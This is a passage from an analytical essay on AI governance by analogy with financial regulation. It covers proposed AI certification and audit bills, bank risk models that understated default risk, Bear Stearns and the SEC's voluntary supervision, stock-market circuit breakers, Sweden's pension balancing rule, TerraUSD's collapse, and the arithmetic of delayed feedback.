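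AI is also harder to inspect than a brokerage. FINRA's examiners can check whether a firm has kept its customers' money separate from its own. Nguyen and colleagues see no settled science for assessing frontier models, partly because a certificate for one version may be of little use in judging the next. They instead recommend continuous monitoring and certifying companies' processes. Compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents among Responsible Care's members, which should make us cautious about process certificates.

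Some test results would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was a national security asset, but an AI regulator would soon hold descriptions of how to misuse every leading model. They suggest publishing simple ratings, giving detailed findings to the company and keeping the most dangerous details classified. Outsiders would then have to trust a rating without seeing the evidence for it, and would find it hard to repeat what Christie and Schultz did.

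FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can afford to lose one. If five AI companies paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, expelling one would cut the regulator's income by 20%. Thomas would instead fund the regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. This would reduce the problem, but Google and some other large sellers of computing power also develop AI models.

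### Licensed private regulators that companies choose

Other proposals would replace the single industry body with several competing ones. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would decide what the oversight had to achieve and license the regulators. Each AI company would choose one, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

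Letting companies choose their regulator is the weak point, because a company may prefer a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they checked no longer chose and paid them. Competition between AI regulators could produce the same dishonesty as Gujarat's old system unless the government could tell good oversight from bad, and there is no agreed measure of AI safety for it to use.

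Credit rating agencies are a useful precedent. Companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate them, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Default rates eventually exposed the inflated ratings, but only after investors had lost money. For AI, they would separate the functions. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutes and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations.

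In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, adapted the idea of licensed private regulators. As first drafted, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also reduce what they would pay for a mistake. If the certifier were too lenient, the public would lose some of the deterrent effect of lawsuits and get little in return.

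AB 1405, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, focused on auditors. It proposed that they enrol with the state and follow independence rules, and it offered developers no legal shield. California has since enacted an auditor framework that is closer to this approach. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* groups Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, with laws in California and New York as part of an increasingly consistent approach by the states, and calls for a federal framework to build on them.

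Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside evaluation of the largest AI developers. The company shared it privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind it covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

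The government would have limited power to act on such a report. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on AI audits and incident reports.

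Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory has yet caused harm on that scale. The bill would let the department act before such harm occurred, but only if it persuaded a judge that the harm was coming. Much would therefore depend on the evaluators. Registration might exclude incompetent ones, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered evaluator.

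The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, also requires independent audits, but it would give the government a quicker remedy by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model through an emergency order, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

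| Arrangement | Who checks | Who could stop a firm or model | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASD and FINRA | The body's own examiners | The body, subject to SEC review | Decades of operation, with mixed results |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market | None; a proposal |
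| Treasury plan | Undecided | Undecided | None; no regulator created |
| Regulatory markets for AI | A licensed regulator that the company chooses | Depends on the powers in the licence | None for frontier AI |
| California's auditor framework | A credentialed auditor, if the developer hires one | The framework does not make release depend on an audit | No outcome data yet |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None; an early draft |
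| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary | None; a pending bill |

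## Bank capital: requirements set by the banks' own risk models

FINRA sends its own examiners to check on brokers, but bank supervisors rely on the largest banks to measure their own risk. Since 2007, many large banks have used their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and these estimates determine how much of the banks' funding must come from shareholders. The requirement therefore rises and falls automatically with the measured risk.

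A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including customers' deposits. The rest comes from shareholders and is called capital, or equity. Losses fall on the shareholders first, so a bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8 can lose 8 before its depositors and other lenders lose money. Shareholders tend to prefer a smaller stake, because it earns a higher return in good years and governments often protect depositors in bad ones. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

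### How a lower estimate saves capital

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, agreed the first international minimum in 1988. Under these rules, known as Basel I, each type of asset had a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%, and

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, however sound the company. A bank therefore needed no more capital to lend to a shaky firm at a high interest rate than to lend to a safe one.

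Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, aimed to remove this incentive by letting banks estimate the risk of each borrower. A bank's model calculates the probability that a company will default within a year, and a standard formula converts that probability into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. But supervisors had a great deal to check, because many banks have more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

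Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and its model lowers their average risk weight from 100% to 50%. The requirement falls from

0.08 × 1.00 × 100 = 8

to

0.08 × 0.50 × 100 = 4.

The bank can pay the spare 4 to its shareholders or use it to support another 100 of similar loans. If it makes the extra loans, it will have loans of 200 and capital of 8, so a 4% loss would wipe out the shareholders, compared with 8% before. Regulators intended banks to make this saving when their loans are half as risky, but a bank saves just as much when its model understates the risk, and it is then more likely to fail.

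### German loans that defaulted more often than predicted

Behn and colleagues tested the models with the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach. These banks had to move their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years each bank had loans under both the new rules and the old. Each bank estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital requirement.

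When the estimates affected capital requirements, the models predicted that 1.8% of borrowers would default each year on average, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did. The predicted default rates were about right or slightly too high when the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

The two sets of borrowers might have differed, so the economists also looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of the 45 banks. Banks whose estimates determined their capital requirements put the same company's chance of defaulting within a year 22–29% lower than other banks did in the same year. Correcting an error of that size for a typical borrower would raise the capital requirement from 5.2 to about 6 for every 100 lent without collateral.

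The errors were largest for the loans that looked safest. A small understatement of the probability of default also reduces required capital most for these loans, because the standard formula is steepest at low probabilities.

| Default probability reported by the bank | Actual defaults compared with predicted | Capital required per 100 of unsecured lending | Capital if based on actual defaults |
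|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The economists roughly estimated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates for their unsecured lending.

The recession of 2008–09 does not explain the gap, which persisted through the recovery. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities than other banks for the same company in the same year. The 45 banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%. This suggests that they knew these loans were risky, although the economists could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The study shows that banks held less capital than regulators intended, but not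 that any of them failed as a result.

### Trading losses and a late penalty

A bank may not learn for years whether a loan was a mistake, but it knows its trading profit or loss at the end of each day. Banks measure trading risk with value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred, so counting those days tests whether the reported figure is accurate.

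Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 breaches. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but most of the breaches came during the crisis. The models overstated risk in the calm years, when banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter (2002–06) and 0.15 (after 2009), and greatly understated it in 2007–09, when the average was 1.52.

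The crisis surprised everyone, so the economists compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches the following quarter. Banks short of equity also reported VaR figures that responded less to recent market swings, as though they had chosen milder assumptions.

Supervisors do penalise breaches. They normally set the capital for trading risk at three times the bank's ten-day VaR, and they raise the multiplier, up to a maximum of four, for a bank with too many breaches over the past year. The penalty is smaller than it looks. A bank that understates its risk by 25% and pays the top multiplier needs capital of

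4 × 0.75 = 3

times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank with no penalty, although it will also face closer scrutiny. The penalty also comes late. A bank that is short of capital saves some now and may have to pay only after markets have recovered and it can raise money more cheaply.

Multipliers start to rise at the fifth breach in a year. Banks that just passed this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks that just stayed below it. Begley and colleagues think that banks past the threshold under-reported more because they had already incurred much of the cost of breaching. Some of those banks may have had worse models, but the economists doubt that model quality would change so abruptly between four breaches and five.

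### Lying and choosing a flattering model

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. A bank that uses default estimates only to choose its borrowers wants them to be accurate, but once they also determine its capital requirement, it has a reason to want them low, because lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold.

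The most obvious way for a bank to get a low figure is to lie, for example by reporting a default risk of 1% when it believes the risk is 2%. But a bank can also get one without lying. Suppose the true risk is 2% and five reasonable models put it at 1.6%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.4%. On average the models are right, but a bank that adopts the lowest will understate its risk by a fifth, and it can defend its choice to any inspector. Banks have similar freedom in choosing data. They typically base VaR on the past one to three years of market prices, and the shorter period may leave out the last crisis.

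In Germany, selective use of information seems to have mattered more than falsification. Banks did not lower their estimates of default risk for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new rules, but the errors were worse for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual default rates by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less inclined to include unfavourable judgements that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. They say their paper is not about fraud, though the higher interest rates suggest that bank staff had noticed the risk.

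The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Penalties can deter lying, and Sizova has modelled how a regulator could set them together with capital requirements so that honest reporting pays. Penalties are less useful against a bank that chose the most convenient of several respectable methods. To prevent that, a regulator has to restrict the choice, for example by fixing the method before anyone sees the results.

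### Five investment banks that could leave

From 2004 the SEC, which supervises FINRA, let large securities firms calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses with mathematical models instead of its standard rule. In return, the parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group, unless it already had a main supervisor. The firms wanted the more favourable capital treatment and needed a group-wide supervisor to avoid restrictions on their business in the European Union. Five firms came under the SEC's group-wide supervision: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

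In March 2008 Bear Stearns' lenders withdrew their funding within a week, and JPMorgan bought the firm with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital requirement through its last week. Its assets were about 33 times its capital, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). A fall of about 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the shareholders. The programme required capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets but set no limit on total assets. A firm whose capital is 3% of its assets can report a ratio of 10% if the average risk weight of those assets is 30%.

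SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns' holdings of mortgage securities had exceeded its internal limits, and that its risk department was understaffed and some of its employees lacked expertise in mortgages. They did not make the firm reduce its holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms before finishing its inspections, and its staff let the firms' internal auditors do work that the rules assigned to external ones. The audit is evidence of poor supervision, but it does not prove that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns, because the inspector general did not try to establish why the firm collapsed.

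By late September Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had been flawed from the start because firms could leave whenever they liked, and confirmed that it was ending.

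The audit partly supports Cox, though he had an interest in blaming the law rather than his agency. Staff behaved as though they had no mandate to demand more capital from a firm above the 10% minimum. But compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve was not enough to keep Citigroup from needing a government rescue that November. Making the SEC's programme compulsory would have stopped firms from leaving, but Bear Stearns would still have passed its capital test.

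### Looser in booms, tighter in slumps

Risk models can make a slump worse even when banks use them honestly. Banks fit the models to past data, so estimates of risk fall after several good years and rise after bad ones. Required capital therefore tends to fall in booms and rise in slumps, a pattern called procyclicality, and it may be at its lowest just before losses arrive.

Suppose that a bank has loans of 100 with an average risk weight of 50%, so it needs capital of 4, and it has 5. In a recession it loses 0.5, which leaves 4.5, and its models raise the average weight to 75%. It now needs about 6. If investors won't supply the difference, it must shrink until its capital is sufficient:

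4.5 ÷ (0.08 × 0.75) = 75.

The bank has to cut its lending by about a quarter. That is sensible for one bank, but if all banks do it, sound companies lose credit, more of them default, and the models' risk estimates rise again.

Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, tries to offset this with a counter-cyclical buffer. National authorities can demand extra capital when credit is growing unusually fast and release it in a slump. They consult a standard indicator, the amount of credit in the economy relative to its long-run trend, but they make the final decision, so the buffer uses human judgement to correct a rule that already adjusted itself.

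### Limits that don't depend on the bank's model

Basel III also limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under its output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights would produce. In the earlier example, the model could reduce the standard requirement of 8 only to 5.8. The bank would save 2.2 instead of 4, so it would have less reason to look for a model that gives low estimates.

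A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, ignoring risk weights. A requirement based on it is much harder to reduce by changing a model, but it is crude. Basel III's basic minimum is 3%. Bear Stearns had assets 33 times its capital, a ratio of about 3% on the simplest measure. Basel III also counts some exposures that this measure leaves out, so Bear Stearns might have failed the test, but not by a wide margin on these figures alone. A bank that cares only about its leverage ratio also has a reason to replace government bonds with riskier assets that pay more.

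In a stress test, the supervisor uses its own models to estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. This means the bank no longer measures its own risk, but the supervisor has to decide how much to reveal about its models. Zhao (2023) notes that publishing them can help banks understand how their assets would perform in different conditions. It could also show banks which assets are riskier than the models estimate. Hassabis's plan to test AI models on problems their developers haven't seen involves the same trade-off.

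Defenders of the banks' models can fairly reply that simple rules also encourage gaming, as Basel I did by requiring the same capital for loans to safe and risky companies. The approved German models were also better than those still awaiting approval at predicting which companies would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated risk overall, which is an argument for correcting them rather than abandoning them. After the reform, banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to companies they rated as safe, as regulators had hoped. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the benefits of this lending outweighed the loss of capital. Only the largest banks could afford to adopt the models, so smaller banks lost business to them.

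Banks can also inflate the capital side of the ratio. When European authorities told banks to raise their capital ratios in 2011, many did so largely by shrinking the deductions from capital that the rules require, according to *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*. Their shareholders' equity had not risen to match and they had not reduced their risks, yet national authorities seem to have tolerated it. Neither an output floor nor a leverage ratio would prevent this, because both depend on capital being measured accurately.

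American banking agencies proposed another package of changes to capital requirements in March 2026, according to Simpson Thacher lawyers on a Columbia Law School blog.

### Borrowing the idea for AI

Some AI researchers want to copy the parts of bank regulation that respond to measured risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for the models that AI companies use internally. "Macro-prudential" regulation deals with dangers that build up across an industry, such as one method that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. Companies would report such dangers to a government clearinghouse, and the controls on each model would tighten as its scores on three measures worsened.

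The main score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are ratings between 0 and 1. Another score adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and hours count for more when the testers are independent or have deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing through the ordinary interface counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with bad scores might lose access to networks and tools, or its developer might have to deploy it more slowly and pay for more audits. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly, as the counter-cyclical buffer rises in a credit boom.

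Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important way the system could fail. If a company rated its model at 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for reach, the product would be 0.20. Slightly lower ratings of 0.4 and 0.3 would reduce it to 0.12, cutting the score by 40% with no change to the model. Mehta's remedies resemble Basel's. Standard tables would set a minimum for the ratings, companies would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could penalise serious misreporting.

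Another problem, which standard tables would not fix, is that Mehta's autonomy rating compares each model with the most autonomous system in the industry. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous by this measure, a model rated 1 would drop to 0.5, and its score would halve even though it was as dangerous as before. Mehta's system includes separate triggers for dangerous capabilities, which could catch some of these cases. A fixed scale would be safer, although someone would have to keep it up to date.

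The larger difficulty is checking the scores against actual outcomes. Economists could expose the German banks because the central bank knew which borrowers had defaulted, and trading desks produce a profit or loss every day. AI catastrophes have so far been too rare to provide such a test. Mehta acknowledges that AI companies have no balance sheet of risks to audit and that no market continually reprices the danger they pose. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in a panic, so a regulator that set its safeguards too low might have no way to contain the damage.

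The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, which Congress might later make compulsory. The SEC's experience suggests that companies would join while the controls were cheap and could threaten to leave once they became expensive. Either way, the system would be safer with minimum requirements that didn't depend on the scores, such as basic security and outside testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some harmless models would face unnecessary checks, but no developer could avoid them by giving its own model a better rating.

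## Rules that adjust automatically: market halts, pensions and a stablecoin

Banks can lower their capital requirements because they build the models used to calculate those requirements. Other automatic rules depend on figures that are much harder to manipulate. Many stock exchanges halt trading when a share index falls by a preset percentage, and Sweden trims its state pensions when the system's liabilities exceed its assets. Such rules can still fail, because people may act before a rule takes effect, or it may take effect too late or do too little.

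### China's four-day circuit breaker

In the summer of 2015 the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months. China's securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far in one day. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the rest of the day.

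On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by 1.12 p.m., triggering a pause. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening and reached 7% a minute or two after the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell as the index approaches a trigger and so speed up the fall.

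The regulator also said that the rule was not the main reason for the slump, and some of the fall would probably have happened without a circuit breaker. That week the yuan reached a five-year low, and new figures showed that manufacturing had shrunk for the tenth month in a row. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was also about to expire.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in minute-by-minute prices of futures on the index (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*). They found sudden price jumps in 13 of the 2,700 minutes they studied before the rule began (0.48%) and in 10 of 624 minutes while it was in force (1.6%). Jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% trigger. They found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index moved just as far without a circuit breaker.

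This is weak evidence, because it rests on ten jumps in four days. The economists also assume there was no major economic news on those days, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the yuan. They left out all trading after the 5% pauses, so their results do not cover the rush from 5% to 7%, the most dramatic part of both days.

The regulator could have foreseen some of the trouble by testing the rule on past prices. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that it would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

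### Why traders sell before a halt

An investor who needs cash by the end of the day normally sells her shares gradually, to avoid pushing down the price. If a halt seems likely, waiting could leave her with shares she can't sell. She gains by selling immediately at any discount smaller than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a halt and *L* is the loss she expects if a halt stops her from selling.

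Suppose *L* is 4%. When the index is far from the trigger and *p* is only 5%, she will accept a price 0.2% lower to sell now, but if *p* rises to 75%, she will accept one 3% lower. If the index is then only two percentage points above the trigger, selling by investors like her can push it down to the trigger. Their selling also raises *p* for everyone else, so expecting a halt can cause one.

Buyers make the problem worse, because they too could get stuck and will want a lower price to compensate. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market with both groups in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, prices swing more and trading surges as the trigger approaches, and they found broadly the same pattern in American futures prices between 2013 and 2020.

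*L* depends on the length of the halt. Most investors lose little from a 15-minute pause, but they can lose a lot when the market closes for the day. Under China's rule, a fall only two percentage points larger than the one that triggered the pause closed the market, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Analysts and investors thought the triggers were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). A low trigger also halts trading on more ordinary bad days, especially in a volatile market like China's.

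American exchanges had made a similar mistake almost twenty years earlier. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes their first rule, from 1988, which halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points (12% at the time) and again at 400 points (19%). As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by October a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%.

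On 27 October 1997 that trigger halted trading for 30 minutes. When the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed early. SEC staff pointed out that falls as large as the one that triggered the halt had occurred on 11 days since 1945 without trading needing to stop. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. Those proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without a halt. Since 2012 the triggers have been 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day.

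AI rules with a threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power could go out of date, as the Dow's point triggers did. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the threshold, whether or not they are dangerous.

Anticipation could also undermine the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis's standards body might call. If companies expected it to begin when any model reached a known score, each would have a reason to finish its largest training run first. They would have less reason to hurry before a short pause than before an indefinite one, just as investors have less reason to rush to trade before a halt that lasts only 15 minutes.

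### The American halts of March 2020

The 7% trigger stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The table shows how far the S&P 500 index fell from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
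| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The index kept falling after every halt but never reached the next trigger at 13%. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that prices settled at levels unrelated to the triggers.

That argument is stronger for the 13% trigger than for the 7% one. On three of the four days, trading stopped less than six minutes after the market opened, and on 16 March it stopped after one second, which left investors little time to rush to sell. The Working Group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms, so the industry was largely judging its own rule.

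Other researchers disagree about the halts. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' international trade association, reports that traders held back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model of anticipated halts, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before trading stopped. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he suggests the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

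We can't tell from the timing of the recovery whether the halts helped, because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates nearly to zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later. The four halts show that a circuit breaker with widely spaced triggers and short pauses can operate without starting a collapse like China's, but not that it prevented one.

Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, a trigger based on volatility reduces the magnet effect. Such a trigger would be less likely to stop an orderly fall after bad news but harder for investors to predict.

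South Korea's rule stops trading for 20 minutes only after the KOSPI index has stayed at least 8% down for a minute, and a 10-minute auction then sets a single opening price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The one-minute condition keeps momentary drops from triggering a halt. The exchange still halted trading on 28 July 2026 and again the next day. The second halt was at least the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Traders will learn to plan around an emergency rule that takes effect this often.

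### How Sweden cuts its pensions

Sweden's main state pension has to balance its finances over decades. Workers pay a fixed share of their earnings, which mostly goes straight to current pensioners, and reserve funds cover any shortfall. Ole Settergren led the development of the rule that keeps the system solvent. In *Financial and Inter-generational Balance* (2003), he explains that the rule is meant to keep the contribution rate fixed, which makes the value of pensions less certain.

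Each year the pension authority calculates

balance ratio = assets ÷ liabilities.

The assets are the reserve funds plus the estimated value of future contributions, and the liabilities are the pensions that people have already earned. If the ratio is at least 1, those pension rights normally grow in line with average incomes. If it falls below 1, the authority multiplies the growth by the ratio:

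new value = old value × (1 + income growth) × balance ratio.

The ratio for 2011 was 0.9549, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009*. With income growth of 3%, for example, the calculation would be

1.03 × 0.9549 ≈ 0.984.

Pension rights would fall by 1.6% instead of rising by 3%. The cut reduces the system's liabilities, which helps close the gap. When the ratio rises above 1 again, pensions grow faster than incomes until they have caught up.

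The 2008 financial crisis was the first event severe enough to trigger the rule. The reserve funds had lost heavily on shares, and the formula used the funds' market value at year-end. In 2009, before the first cut took effect, parliament replaced that value with a three-year average.

Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose that liabilities are 100, future contributions are worth 88, and the reserve funds were worth 12 for two years before falling to 8. Under the original formula the ratio is

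(88 + 8) ÷ 100 = 0.96.

The three-year average of the funds is about 10.7, which gives a ratio of about 0.987. The cut shrinks from 4% to 1.3%.

Parliament left the formula alone while share prices were rising and changed it when pensioners were about to lose money, the year before an election. This could be counted as a failure, because a rule isn't automatic in any useful sense if politicians soften it whenever it hurts voters.

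I think the change was mostly a sensible correction, though. Share prices on one day in December are a poor measure of a system whose debts stretch over decades. Averaging also works in both directions, so a bad year keeps the ratio down after the market has recovered. And parliament let the rule cut indexation by a further 4.5% for 2011.

The rule also meant that politicians had to pass a law to prevent a pension cut, rather than to make one. Parliament made a limited change to one measurement and kept the rest of the rule, whereas China's regulator abandoned its whole rule after four days.

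### The coin that paid its debts in its own shares

TerraUSD, or UST, was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at a fixed price, in this case one dollar. Some stablecoin issuers hold dollars or safe bonds and use them to buy back coins, but UST relied mainly on a second token, LUNA. Terra's software let anyone exchange one UST for one dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or one dollar's worth of LUNA for a new UST.

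If the price of UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA and sell that for a profit of two cents. The software destroyed the UST, and the smaller supply helped to push the price back towards a dollar. But each exchange also created more LUNA:

new LUNA = UST exchanged ÷ price of LUNA.

At a LUNA price of $80, redeeming a billion UST would create 12.5 million new LUNA tokens. At $1 it would create a billion, and at one cent, 100 billion. New tokens dilute the value of existing ones, so a wave of redemptions lowers the price and makes the next wave more damaging.

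LUNA's value depended heavily on confidence that UST would keep growing. The Tie's *Trial of the Lunatics* (2022), published during the collapse, explained that growth in UST pushed up LUNA's price when markets were rising, but that the process could reverse when they fell. Many people held UST because Anchor, a lending service, promised high yields on deposits, and by May 2022 investors increasingly doubted that it could keep paying them.

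In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) used transaction records to reconstruct the run. On 7 May a few large holders of UST adjusted their positions. Other large traders, who could see these transactions on Terra's public ledger, followed. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors got out first and lost much less than smaller investors, who left later. The system collapsed in three days, wiping out about $50 billion in market value. Liu and colleagues think manipulation by a single outsider is an unlikely explanation.

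Terra had excellent data on the price of UST, which anyone could see from moment to moment, and its software carried out exchanges without waiting for a committee. The problem was that the rule defended UST with a token that lost its value when people lost confidence in UST. The public ledger helped investors pull out sooner. Liu and colleagues also found that even insiders struggled to judge the growing risk and adjust the system's settings, and that decentralised decision-making made the instability worse.

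Sweden's rule does not have this weakness, because a cut in indexation reduces the pension system's liabilities even if pensioners have lost all faith in it. The specialised AI insurer that Trout proposes, which leading developers might own, could have the same weakness. If its reserves consisted of shares in AI companies, or of promises from its members to pay more in an emergency, an AI disaster could destroy the money meant to pay for the damage.

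### Why slow measurement calls for gentle correction

The slump of 2008 did not reach Swedish pensioners until 2010. A little mathematics shows why such delays matter. Let *x* be an error, meaning the gap between a result and its target. In each period, a regulator corrects a fraction *k* of the error that existed *d* periods earlier:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−*d*).

With no delay, this simplifies to

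*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*) · *x*(*t*),

so the error dies away if *k* is between 0 and 2. Above 1 the regulator overshoots, but by less each time.

With a delay of one period, we can look for solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same number *r* in every period. That number must satisfy

*r*² − *r* + *k* = 0.

When *k* is more than ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*k*. The error then swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if *k* is below 1. For any delay, the limit is

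*k* < 2 sin(π ÷ (4*d* + 2)).

This gives about 0.62 for a delay of two periods and 0.45 for three.

The next table starts with an error of 100 that appears suddenly at step 0.

| Step | No delay, *k* = 0.8 | Delay of 1, *k* = 0.8 | Delay of 2, *k* = 0.8 | Delay of 2, *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 | 80 |
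| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 | 24 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 | 12 |
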